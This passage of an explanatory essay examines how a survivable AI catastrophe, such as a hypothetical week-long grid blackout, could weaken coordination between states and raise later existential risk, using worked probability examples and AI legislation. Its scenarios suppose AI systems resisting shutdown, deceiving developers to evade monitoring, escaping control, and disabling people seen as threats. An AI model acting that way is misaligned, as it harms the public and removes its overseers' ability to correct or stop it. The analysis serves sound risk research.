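# How a catastrophic AI incident could raise the later risk of existential catastrophe

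## What catastrophic and existential risks are, and how they overlap

Researchers who study very large disasters sort them into two overlapping groups. A global catastrophe does serious damage to human well-being across the world, whether or not humanity recovers. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Advanced artificial intelligence could in principle cause either one. A first AI disaster that was very large but survivable might also change politics and institutions in ways that make a second, unrecoverable one more likely.

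Suppose a rogue AI system shuts down the power grids of several countries for a week. Hospitals run short of generator fuel, water pumps stop, payments fail, and thousands of people die. Engineers then restore the grids, and most of the physical damage is repaired within a year or two. The political effects could last longer. Governments might stop believing each other's assurances about AI, and some might halt their own AI programmes while others hid theirs or sped them up. These effects could matter more in the long run than the blackout itself, but a count of that week's deaths and financial losses would leave them out.

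### The main definitions

In their edited volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) define "global catastrophic risk" loosely as any risk that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. As a rough guide, they exclude a disaster that causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage, such as a major earthquake, but include one that causes 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses, such as an influenza pandemic, even if some region of the world escapes unharmed. They see no need for a precise cut-off between the two. Disasters on the larger scale have happened many times. Bostrom and Cirkovic's partial list includes the Black Death, the Spanish flu, both world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward.

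The week-long blackout would probably fall in the unclear range between the lower and upper markers. World output is somewhat more than $100 trillion a year, so even stopping the entire world economy for a week would cost about $2 trillion in lost production. A blackout in several countries would have to last much longer, or set off something worse, to reach the upper marker.

In Bostrom's work, the idea of existential risk came before that of catastrophic risk. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and severely reduce its potential. He chose that phrase over "the human species" because people's descendants could change so much that biologists would call them a new species, without anything of value necessarily being lost.

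Bostrom places risks on a grid. One axis is scope, meaning how many people a disaster would affect, and the other is severity, meaning how badly. The 2002 version had only six cells. The fuller one, from Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, has fifteen, with an example for nearly every cell:

| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan-generational (all or almost all future generations) | Loss of one Picasso painting | Destruction of cultural heritage | Existential catastrophe |
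| Trans-generational (numerous generations) | Loss of one beetle species | Dark age | Ageing |
| Global | Warming of 0.01 °C | Thinning of the ozone layer | Short-lived global tyranny |
| Local | One extra vehicle in traffic | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Personal | Loss of one hair | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |

Global catastrophic risks occupy the region where scope is at least global and severity is at least endurable. Existential risks are in the top right corner of that region. Probability would be a third axis. A short-lived tyranny over the whole world is in the global row, but it would move up into the corner if it became permanent.

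Extinction is one of four kinds of existential catastrophe that Bostrom describes. In the second, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature. In the third, humanity reaches maturity in a hopelessly flawed form. In the fourth, it reaches maturity with good prospects but then ruins them.

Ord (2020), also a philosopher, defines existential risks more briefly in *The Precipice* as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". His definition covers extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia. It excludes a new dark age, however terrible, as long as it ends.

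Everything then depends on the word "potential". Suppose it means the best future that is still possible. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out a problem with that reading. Imagine a world dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance that someone will one day overthrow it. The best future is still possible, so on this reading humanity has lost no potential at all, which seems wrong. Greaves concludes that the definition should rest on expected value, the average value of all possible futures weighted by their probability. In simplified form, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

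E[V] − E[V given C] > α × (E[V] − E[V given X])

Here V is the value of the future, X is immediate and painless extinction, and α is "a large fraction". The event C must destroy a large part of the value that extinction would destroy. Greaves would refine "given C" to cover only what C causes, not what it merely reveals. Otherwise, discovering that a dictatorship is permanent would itself count as the catastrophe.

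To illustrate the test, suppose the future is worth 100 units in expectation before the event, nothing after extinction, and 2 units under a permanent dictatorship, and that a successful revolt would restore the full 100. With a 1 per cent chance of revolt, the expected value after the takeover is about 3 units. The loss of 97 units is large enough to make the takeover an existential catastrophe even if α is 90 per cent. A blackout whose after-effects cut the expected value from 100 to 99 would fall far below the threshold, though it would still have added to existential risk. Greaves admits that α is somewhat arbitrary and that 50 per cent would be as reasonable as 90, so the boundary of the existential category is a little blurred.

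### What legislators mean by "catastrophic"

AI laws use "catastrophic" for far smaller harms. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, imposes safety-planning and reporting duties on companies that train the most powerful AI models, which it calls frontier models. The bill's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

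Bostrom and Cirkovic's upper marker is 200,000 times the California figure in deaths and 10,000 times in dollars. Their example of a disaster too small to qualify has 10,000 deaths, which is still 200 times the California figure.

The threshold of 50 people has no special basis in the science of risk. An earlier version of the bill set it at more than 100, according to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly. New York made a similar change to its RAISE Act, which first used the term "critical harm", with a threshold of 100 people dead or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage. The amended act uses "catastrophic risk" and sets the threshold at more than 50 people or more than $1 billion, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy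 Hochul signed the amendment in March 2026 and that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Low thresholds suit laws of this type because legislators want companies to plan for trouble and report it early. A law that applied only after ten million deaths would not serve that purpose. But an incident that counts as "catastrophic" under these laws may be only a local event on Bostrom's grid.

Federal law in the United States is closer to the academic usage, except that it defines existential risk much more narrowly. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, quoted in Pielke's *Global Existential Risks*, reserves "global catastrophic risk" for harm at the scale of civilisation and limits "existential risk" to human extinction. Bostrom and Ord would class a permanent world dictatorship as existential, but it would fall outside the Act's definition.

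### Why the categories are not steps on one scale

The number of deaths alone doesn't determine whether a disaster is catastrophic or existential. Greaves's list of outcomes that worry analysts includes an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the entire world. A regime with good enough surveillance and weapons might do so with little bloodshed, yet still deprive later generations of most of what they could have had.

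Conversely, a pandemic could be a global catastrophe many times over without being an existential one. It might kill several hundred million people and still leave the survivors with libraries, farmland, working governments in many places, and enough time to rebuild. The record of the last hundred years supports the idea that humanity can absorb enormous losses. The Spanish flu, the two world wars and the Holocaust barely show on Bostrom's chart of world population.

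Bostrom and Cirkovic treat existential risks as a subset of global catastrophic risks, and they mention worldwide tyranny as a possible global catastrophe. This classification works if severity is measured by damage to human well-being, but not if it is measured only by deaths and financial losses, since a nearly bloodless takeover might cause too little of either to count as a global catastrophe.

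People living through a disaster may also be unable to tell whether it is existential. In one case that Greaves constructs, a dictatorship has used AI to make its rule permanent, but only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else rationally keeps hoping for a successful revolt. The existential catastrophe happened on the day of the takeover, but nobody outside the regime has the evidence to say so. In its first year, this regime might look the same as the "Nazi-style Reich lasting for a decade" that Bostrom classes as endurable because humanity could eventually recover.

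### The dispute over a sharp line

Many writers on the subject treat the boundary between existential and other harms as the most important one. Their best-known argument is a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors of the first could start again, and civilisation might continue for another billion years.

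Bostrom calculates that if the Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, and a life lasts about a century, some 10^16 lives are still to come. Lowering the probability of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point would then save a hundred million (10^8) lives in expectation. From this Bostrom derives a rule of thumb, "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The calculation assumes that future lives count as much as present ones and that total value is the sum of the value of each life. Readers who reject either assumption will find the gap between the two wars smaller.

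There is also a practical reason for the distinction, which does not depend on those assumptions. Societies have learned to handle fires, epidemics and industrial accidents largely through trial and error. That method cannot work for a disaster that allows no recovery, so precautions have to be in place before it happens. If officials grouped existential risks with ordinary emergencies, they would probably rely on trial and error for both.

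*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues against maxipok, mainly on the grounds that events short of existential catastrophe can also change the whole of the future. The coming century may bring "lock-in", when a distribution of power, a set of values or an institution becomes effectively permanent. A lock-in can be somewhat worse than it might have been without being a disaster, and the difference would last as long as civilisation does.

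The paper's example is a choice about world government. Terrorists have weapons that could kill everyone, and the risk of extinction this century is 1 per cent. A strong world government would bring that risk to zero. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity, and so lower the value of the future by 5 per cent at all later times. Maxipok favours the world government. To show what is wrong with that, the paper splits the effect of any action into two parts:

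effect = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, K is the value of the future if humanity avoids it, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for acting and not acting. If K₀ is 100, the first part (the gain in safety) is 0.01 × 100, or 1, and the second part (the change in the quality of a surviving future) is 1 × (95 − 100), or −5. The world government therefore makes things worse by 4 units, and a rule based only on the first part would not show this loss.

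This objection to maxipok would fail if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best attainable, because the second part of the sum would then always be tiny. Bostrom has said that the concept of existential risk is most useful to the extent that likely futures do divide in this way, and has suggested that many good-enough civilisations would drift towards the best course over time. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the counterexample of an immortal dictator who holds all power. Such a ruler might never learn what is morally valuable, or might learn it and not care, so the resulting world could lie anywhere between terrible and excellent. Different groups might also divide up the resources of space and put them to very different uses, which would again produce a future of middling value. These examples make a clean split look unlikely, but they do not settle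 how much of the range in between is realistic, and the paper itself calls for deep uncertainty about this.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to about disasters whose main danger lies in their aftermath. Maxipok already covers any event that makes a later existential catastrophe more likely, however few people the event itself kills. Bostrom holds that the indirect effect of saving a billion lives on total existential risk, whether it raises or lowers that risk, almost certainly matters more than the direct benefit. The Forethought paper adds a class of after-effects that maxipok would miss, such as an AI disaster leaving the world permanently a little more authoritarian but no closer to extinction or collapse. It also describes how a temporary condition can become a lasting one. For example, a dictator secures power for ten years, uses them to secure twenty more, and within those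 twenty gains the advanced AI that makes the regime permanent. The line between catastrophic and existential risks therefore works well for sorting final outcomes, but it is a poor guide to which events deserve attention, because an event that is not itself existential may later lead to an existential catastrophe.

### Kinds of AI incident and uncontrolled projects

AI incidents can begin in three ways, and the blackout could have begun in any of them. In malicious use, people direct an AI system to do harm, as when a hostile government or criminal group orders it to attack the grids. In a malfunction, the system does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted, such as cutting the power in pursuit of some other goal and resisting attempts to stop it. California's legislators wrote of "catastrophic risks from both malicious uses and malfunctions", and gave hacking, biological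 attacks and loss of control as examples. In a systemic failure, which is harder to foresee, no one intends harm and no single system breaks. For example, grid operators in neighbouring countries might each install a controller that works well alone, but the controllers might then react to one another until every grid goes down. The origin affects what happens next, because an attack has a culprit to punish and a malfunction has a developer to question, while a systemic failure may have neither. Investigators may also need months to identify the origin, and rival governments could act before then.

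No AI incident up to December 2026, including the widely reported ones of that year, has come close to causing ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars in losses. A first AI catastrophe is still hypothetical, so arguments about its after-effects must rely on reasoning and on the history of other disasters.

The after-effect of most concern is the growth of uncontrolled AI projects, which are efforts to build very capable AI where the developers cannot reliably control what they are building and no outside body can check or stop them. Either condition alone is less dangerous. If a laboratory has poor control of its models but a regulator can inspect it and shut it down, someone can still correct its mistakes. A secret military programme whose engineers can control their system may threaten its enemies, but it does not threaten everyone through loss of control. When both conditions hold,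 no outside body can catch the developers' errors.

Outsiders' ability to learn that a developer is losing control of an AI, and to stop the project, is a matter of degree. Under California's Senate Bill 53, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Outsiders thus have some chance of learning that control is slipping. Stopping the project would be harder, as the law firm Cooley describes both the California and the New York law as focused on transparency and reporting, without prescriptive limits on deployment. California's definition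 of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so even the reporting rules might not cover an AI programme that the federal government ran itself.

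## How a survivable catastrophe can add to existential risk

A survivable AI disaster could lead to an existential catastrophe in four stages. First, the disaster does enormous damage, but humanity survives. Second, states and developers find it harder to agree on limits to dangerous AI work, or to check that everyone keeps to them. Third, as a result, more uncontrolled AI projects go ahead or existing ones become less careful. Fourth, one of those projects builds a system that its developers cannot control, and the system causes an existential catastrophe.

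Suppose that after the week-long blackout, one of the affected governments suspects that a rival's laboratory released the rogue system, and the rival denies it. Talks on mutual inspection of AI laboratories break down. Both governments move their most advanced AI work into secret military programmes, and managers in both programmes cut months of safety testing to stay ahead. Five years later, one programme loses control of a system far more capable than the one that attacked the grids. The blackout did no direct damage to humanity's long-term prospects, but without it the two governments might have agreed to inspections that could have prevented the later accident.

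This sequence could stop at any stage. The rival might open its records and clear itself, both governments might be frightened enough to sign the inspection agreement after all, or the secret programmes might turn out to be careful or lucky. Evidence for one stage therefore does little to support the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes this point about all arguments of this type.

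The second stage, the loss of coordination, is what turns a disaster into a continuing danger. A society can keep its equipment, expertise and knowledge but lose the ability to mobilise them. Sienicki and Sienicki attribute this loss to broken communications, strained budgets, unreliable information and political conflict. They focus mainly on how a society responds to the crisis itself. Agreement on limits to AI is more fragile because it depends on trust between rivals, which can fail even while communications and government still function.

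A disaster that wrecked data centres and the electricity supply would slow every AI developer, including the reckless ones, because training a very capable model takes large data centres and a lot of electricity. The four-stage path is most plausible for a disaster that badly damages trust but leaves the means of building AI mostly intact.

Studies of AI risk seldom trace how one catastrophe could lead to another. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) notes that the literature often neglects second-order effects, the unintended consequences of a first effect, such as the political instability that might follow mass unemployment from automation. Chin's pathway for the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons runs from a capable model, through the release of a harmful agent, to mass injury and death, which is roughly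 where the path to a second catastrophe starts.

### Existential risk factors

Ord defines an existential risk factor as a situation, state of affairs or event that may not be an existential risk itself, but that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves humanity less able to respond to one (as summarised by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022, in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*). Distrust between states is one example, and a first AI catastrophe would be another.

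The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *existential risk factor* defines the opposite, an existential security factor, as something that lowers the probability of existential catastrophe. A working system of laboratory inspections would be an example. A disaster could therefore raise existential risk by destroying a protection, even if it created no new danger.

Ord measures a risk factor by how much total existential risk would fall if that factor were removed from the coming century. Health researchers similarly estimate how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked, even though smoking is not itself a disease. Ord explained the method in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), a podcast interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. His main example was war between great powers, which he thought accounted for about a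 tenth of all existential risk this century.

He also guessed, very roughly, that climate change contributes between 0.1 and 1 percentage point of existential risk over the century as a risk factor, compared with about 0.1 points as a direct cause. Most of the indirect contribution comes from the strain that climate change puts on relations between countries and on their capacity to deal with other problems. An AI disaster could strain the same relations much more suddenly.

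The method puts risks and risk factors on one scale, so a government could compare the danger from asteroids with the danger from international mistrust. Because factors overlap, their contributions need not add up to the total. Ord warned in the interview that the idea is easy to abuse, because nearly everything affects existential risk at least slightly, even the quality of schools. People could therefore use the concept to justify whatever they already wanted to work on. So even if a first AI catastrophe would be a risk factor, its importance depends on how much it would raise existential risk.

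### The formula, and why the difference must be causal

The risk that a first catastrophe adds is

added risk = P(F) × (R₁ − R₀)

P(F) is the probability of the first catastrophe, R₁ is the probability of a later existential catastrophe if the first one happens, and R₀ is the probability of a later existential catastrophe if something prevents the first one. The formula follows from Ord's imaginary button. Pressing the button changes nothing if no first catastrophe was coming, and lowers the later risk from R₁ to R₀ if one was.

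R₀ must be the risk in the worlds that would have suffered the disaster, with only the disaster removed. Worlds that were never going to have a disaster may have been safer to begin with, so it would be a mistake to use their risk instead.

An invented example shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose half of all possible worlds are careful with AI and half are reckless. A careful world has a 5 per cent chance of a first catastrophe and a 5 per cent later existential risk, while a reckless world has a 25 per cent chance and a 20 per cent risk. Suppose also that the first catastrophe has no effect on what comes later. An analyst who compared worlds with and without a first catastrophe would find a later risk of 17.5 per cent in the first group and 11.6 per cent in the second. The gap of nearly 6 percentage points arises because five out of six worlds that suffer a first catastrophe are reckless,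 so preventing that catastrophe would save its victims but would not change the later existential risk.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord distinguishes causal from evidential changes in risk, using climate change as the example. Efforts to cut emissions lowered the risk causally, by putting the world on a lower emissions path than it would otherwise have followed. Climate scientists also narrowed their likely range for the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5 °C to 2.5–4 °C. This change was evidential, because it made extreme warming seem less likely without any change in the climate itself.

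An AI disaster would probably change risk estimates in both ways. The blackout might show that AI systems are harder to control than most engineers had believed, and a sensible observer would then raise their estimate of existential risk. R₁ − R₀ excludes this rise, since the systems were just as hard to control the day before. Greaves likewise counts only what the event causes as the damage of an existential catastrophe. However, R₁ − R₀ does include any change in later risk caused by people's reactions to the discovery, such as governments demanding inspections or generals hiding their programmes.

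### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that several uncontrolled AI projects are under way, that each has the same probability p of ending in disaster, and that any one failure is enough to cause an existential catastrophe. If the projects fail or succeed independently of one another, the chance that all n of them succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The existential risk is therefore

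risk = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Without a first catastrophe, the world has two such projects, each with a 5 per cent chance of failure. The risk that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 per cent. If a first catastrophe weakens coordination, there are four projects, each with an 8 per cent chance of failure because their developers are in more of a hurry. The risk is then 1 − 0.92⁴, or 28.4 per cent. The extra projects alone would have raised the risk to 18.5 per cent, and the extra hurry alone would have raised it to 15.4 per cent.

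The disaster might instead frighten states into strong coordination, which leaves a single project with a 2 per cent chance of failure. Nobody knows in advance which way the world will go, so R₁ is an average of 28.4 and 2 per cent, weighted by the chance of each reaction:

| Chance that the disaster strengthens coordination | Later existential risk (R₁) | Difference from 9.75% (R₁ − R₀) |
|---|---|---|
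| 0% | 28.4% | +18.6 points |
| 20% | 23.1% | +13.3 points |
| 50% | 15.2% | +5.4 points |
| about 71% | 9.75% | 0 |
| 90% | 4.6% | −5.1 points |

So the disaster raises existential risk unless it strengthens coordination in more than about 71 per cent of cases. Weakening coordination adds 18.6 points of risk, while strengthening it removes only 7.75, so strengthening must be about 2.4 times as likely as weakening to offset it. That ratio stays the same if some disasters leave coordination unchanged.

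The threshold depends heavily on how high existential risk would have been without the disaster. Suppose there would have been three projects, each with a 7 per cent chance of failure. R₀ is then 19.6 per cent, which leaves the disaster less room to raise the risk and more room to lower it, and the disaster lowers existential risk if it strengthens coordination in just over a third of cases. People who think AI development is already going badly therefore have some reason to expect less harm from a disaster than people who think it is going fairly well.

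The added risk is this difference multiplied by P(F). If the first catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance of happening and always weakens coordination, it adds 10 per cent of 18.6 points, or about 1.9 points. Sienicki and Sienicki use a related formula that divides existential risk into two branches, one with a civilisation-scale catastrophe and one without. In the example, if the 9.75 per cent applies to every world without a first catastrophe, the branch with one contributes 10 per cent of 28.4, or 2.8 points, and the other contributes 90 per cent of 9.75, or 8.8 points. But about 1 of those 2.8 points would have been there without the first catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore call their formula an accounting identity, and say that a catastrophe followed by an existential outcome is not by itself proof that one caused the other.

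A more general doubt is that the chance of two catastrophes might always be too small to matter. In the interview, Ord was sceptical of what he called "double catastrophes". Two independent events with a one-in-a-hundred chance each have a one-in-ten-thousand chance of both happening, so the combination matters only if the first makes the second much more likely. Wiblin added that people are drawn to stories in which several things go wrong, because each new detail makes a story easier to picture but less probable.

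Ord's scepticism is most convincing when the second risk is tiny. He put the existential risk from natural pandemics at about one in 10,000 per century. If extreme climate change had a one-in-20 chance of happening and multiplied that risk by ten, it would add only 0.0045 percentage points. Ord's estimate for AI, one of the largest risks on his list, is one in ten over the century. If a first catastrophe with the same one-in-20 chance raised that risk by only a tenth, from 10 to 11 per cent, it would add 0.05 points, eleven times as much. A fairly weak effect can therefore matter more than a strong one if the risk it raises is much larger to begin with.

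### What the example leaves out

Real AI projects would not be independent. Developers read the same research, hire from the same pool of engineers and sometimes copy or steal one another's models. If all four projects relied on the same flawed safety method, they would tend to fail together. If their failures were perfectly correlated, four projects with an 8 per cent risk each would have a combined risk of 8 per cent, and two with a 5 per cent risk each would have a combined risk of 5 per cent. The disaster would then raise existential risk only if it strengthened coordination in less than half of cases, whereas under independence the threshold is 71 per cent. The true figure probably lies between these extremes, so assuming independence overstates the danger of having more projects.

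In an AI race, one developer's decision to cut testing puts pressure on the rest to do the same, so p would tend to rise with n. Secrecy also adds to the risk, because engineers who narrowly avoid losing control of a system learn something that could protect everyone else, but a secret programme is unlikely to publish it. However, a single failure might not be enough to cause an existential catastrophe if other developers had capable systems under control and could use them to contain the runaway one.

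The example also assumes that either an existential catastrophe happens or the future is fine, and that all existential catastrophes are equally bad. The EA Forum's *Total existential risk* describes this as the usual assumption behind comparisons of existential risks, which treat the risks as differing only in probability. The assumption is convenient, but it leaves out changes such as a permanent loss of some political freedom, which the Forethought paper on maxipok would count. It also leaves out the victims of the first catastrophe.

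The assumption also understates the risk of strong coordination. A world with one AI project has fewer chances of losing control, but whoever runs that project may become extremely powerful. The 2 per cent in the example covers only loss of control. If a single project also brought, say, a 5 per cent chance of permanent dictatorship, the total risk in the well-coordinated world would be close to 7 per cent, and the benefit of a good reaction would shrink from 7.75 percentage points to less than 3. States can coordinate in ways that leave power more widely spread, such as by inspecting several projects, so the value of a good reaction depends partly on how they coordinate.

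### Should anyone guard against lesser catastrophes?

Even before the recent progress in AI, people disagreed about whether survivable disasters deserve much attention from those who care mainly about the long-term future. Nick Beckstead, who worked on catastrophic risks at the grant-making Open Philanthropy Project, defended one answer in 2015 in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks*. He distinguished level 1 events, in which one unbroken chain of causes and effects kills hundreds of millions of people, as a very severe pandemic might, from level 2 events, in which the chain ends in human extinction.

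Beckstead used these labels because he was asking whether civilisation could fail to recover from a level 1 event, and the terms "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" partly presuppose the answer. If civilisation never recovered, the level 1 event would itself have been an existential catastrophe.

Beckstead used the term "level 2 focus" for the view that only extinction events matter much for the long term, because humanity would eventually recover from anything less. He associated this view with the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), two research groups that studied existential risk. He quoted Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, who argued that "Humans are smart and adaptable" and that some people would survive most disasters in bunkers stocked with food and medicine.

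Beckstead preferred a dual focus, which guards against both levels. He argued that level 1 events seem much more likely than level 2 events for almost every type of risk, and that there is some chance civilisation would not fully recover from a level 1 event. To use invented figures, if level 1 events are 20 times as likely and civilisation fails to recover fully from one in 20 of them, the two levels contribute equally to the risk of losing humanity's long-term potential. Beckstead gave no exact numbers, but he guessed that the two contributions were roughly similar.

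Beckstead thought recovery was more likely than not. He still argued that nobody has good grounds to be sure of it, because historians disagree about what caused the scientific and social progress of recent centuries, and no disaster since that progress began has killed much more than 5 per cent of the world's people. The Black Death was much deadlier, but it came earlier.

The argument applies even if civilisation does not collapse. One danger Beckstead lists is that a catastrophe would leave worse people and institutions in charge of a technology that must be handled correctly the first time. He thought that a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans whose goals conflict with theirs, would be significantly more likely if less capable scientists built it for an authoritarian regime in a violent world. This scenario resembles the last two stages of the path from a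 first AI catastrophe to an existential one.

A first AI catastrophe might be far smaller than a level 1 event, however. The blackout kills thousands of people, and Beckstead's reasoning about recovery barely applies to a disaster of that size. Colin Rust, commenting on Beckstead's article, pointed out that the First World War was also below level 1, and argued that it probably still caused or worsened both the 1918 influenza pandemic and the Second World War. If Rust is right, a disaster's death toll is a poor guide to how far its after-effects will spread.

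Beckstead made a possible exception for advanced AI. His multiplication works only if lesser disasters are much more common than extinction events, and he thought the two might be about equally likely with AI. A pandemic would have to reach every survivor to cause extinction, and it can't search for them. Muehlhauser argued that a superintelligence could find and disable the people it recognised as a threat. The case for worrying about survivable disasters is therefore weaker for AI if it rests only on how many of them there would be for each extinction event.

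If AI extinction is a serious possibility, anything that raises its probability by even a modest fraction adds a good deal of risk, as the comparison with pandemics showed. The reason for putting AI extinction first is therefore also a reason to worry about a lesser AI disaster that would make extinction more likely.

Another reader, Soeren Mindermann, suggested that a level 1 event might help. If institutions were not going to be ready for AI in time, a disaster that set technology back could give them the years they needed. Beckstead replied in 2015 that civilisation was likely to be reasonably well prepared on its existing course, so a major change of course was more likely to raise the risk than to lower it. This disagreement moved the threshold in the worked example from 71 per cent to about a third. In 2023, by Ord's account, competition between a few AI laboratories turned into a race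 between the largest companies on Earth. That makes the existing course look less safe than Beckstead assumed, which weakens his reply but doesn't show that a disaster would improve matters.

### Accumulation and single shocks

AI could wear down the defences against an existential catastrophe through many smaller disruptions as well as through a single large disaster. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two hypotheses. On the decisive hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically a superintelligence escaping control and causing extinction or irreversible loss. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

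Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulation with a scenario set in 2040. By then, AI-made propaganda and forged video have ruined public debate, and household devices have become easy targets for criminals. Surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into rival blocs. None of these problems alone threatens humanity's survival. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets collapse, and riots follow. Governments are too overwhelmed by their own crises to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

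The attack that triggers Kasirzadeh's scenario resembles the week-long blackout in the four-stage path. The blackout starts the trouble by breaking coordination that had been adequate until then, whereas the attack exposes how little coordination was left after years of decay. A better-coordinated world might have got through the same attack with about a month of disruption.

Preventing a shock removes the added risk if that shock alone would do the damage. But if the damage has accumulated, the world may remain fragile after one cyberattack is stopped, and a financial crash or a border war could be the next trigger. R₁ − R₀ would then be small for each possible trigger, even though the total danger was large. Ord's method still works in such a case, but the imaginary button has to remove a whole condition, such as the decay of trust, instead of one event.

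Contributions to a risk can also add up to more than the whole. Suppose a society can withstand any two of three disruptions but not all three together. Removing any one of them would remove the whole risk, so each would count as responsible for 100 per cent of it, and the three contributions would add up to 300 per cent. Investigators would have no good way to single out one disruption as the cause.

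Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity losing its future, and replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, so a failure in one region can become global, as the COVID-19 pandemic did within months. This explains why a collapse might spread so far and fast, but not why it would be permanent. The pandemic is also an awkward example, because most economies recovered from it. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that the accumulative hypothesis needs further testing, for example with computer simulations of how disruptions interact.

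Permanence is easier to explain on the four-stage path, because it ends with an AI system that nobody can control or shut down. The earlier claims, that a disaster would damage coordination and that more dangerous projects would follow, are weaker. Accumulated harm from AI could make both more plausible. A first catastrophe would damage coordination more if AI had already been eroding trust for years, and several smaller incidents might together have the effects that the argument attributes to one large disaster.

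The two hypotheses also call for different kinds of monitoring. Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of advanced AI development for decisive risks, with international monitoring similar to that for nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each follow one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks that build up across many banks. Both require governments to be willing to share information about AI failures, including their own, and a government that suspects a rival of causing the last disaster has reason to refuse.

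## How disputed blame and secrecy damage trust between states

The inspection talks that failed after the week-long blackout could have broken down in several steps. Ministers would have to tell voters something before investigators had found the cause. The accused government, which may not know the cause either, might suggest that the accuser's grid operators had installed an AI controller badly. Politicians in both countries would find it more popular to blame the other country, because that spares local companies and regulators. Investigators would then ask for the suspected laboratory's records, and it would refuse because they also reveal how its best model works. Each government would see the other's behaviour as proof of bad faith.

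This sequence can damage trust even if nobody lies and the rival did nothing wrong. The damage depends largely on how long the cause stays unclear, and the cause of an AI incident could stay unclear for a long time.

### Why AI incidents are hard to attribute

Attribution means establishing what caused an incident and who is responsible. Physical evidence sometimes makes this easy, as when fallout from Chernobyl led investigators to a Soviet reactor. An AI system mostly leaves traces on computers, and the same traces can have different causes.

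Suppose the grid operator's records show that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on computers by itself, logged in with a valid password and opened the circuit breakers. The model may be at fault because its training left it inclined to get around obstacles. The company running it may be at fault for giving it access it should not have had. Or an attacker may have stolen the password and told the agent what to do, in which case the model was following instructions. An attacker could also exploit a careless deployment of a flawed model, and then everyone involved could truthfully say that someone else was partly to blame.

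Investigators may not even know which model was used. A company that runs a model on its own servers can search its records for the session that caused the damage. But anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters, and run it on private machines without leaving records with any company. Attackers can also divide the work among several models and accounts so that no single company sees the whole operation. Criminals in one country might use servers in a second to run a model from a third. Investigators who found that a Chinese model had attacked the grids would then know very little about the Chinese government's role, although many newspaper readers would probably assume that the government was involved.

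Where good records exist, companies usually hold them. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, points out that private companies control most of the information about how AI systems behave and fail. Regulators generally lack the computing power, technical staff and legal authority to check it. Companies have commercial reasons for secrecy, and publishing a weakness may also help the next attacker. So a government accused of causing the blackout might have to seek proof of its innocence from a company that might be worried about lawsuits. Foreign investigators would also have to consider whether someone had edited the records before handing them over.

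Stopping an attack can be much quicker than establishing who launched it. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which locked files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. An independent researcher halted its spread that evening by buying a web domain, as Wilkinson and colleagues recount. Governments did not formally blame a group linked to North Korea until months later.

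### Rival accounts and withheld evidence

Two governments can see the same evidence, reason correctly and still disagree about who is to blame, because they started with different suspicions. The rule for updating a belief is

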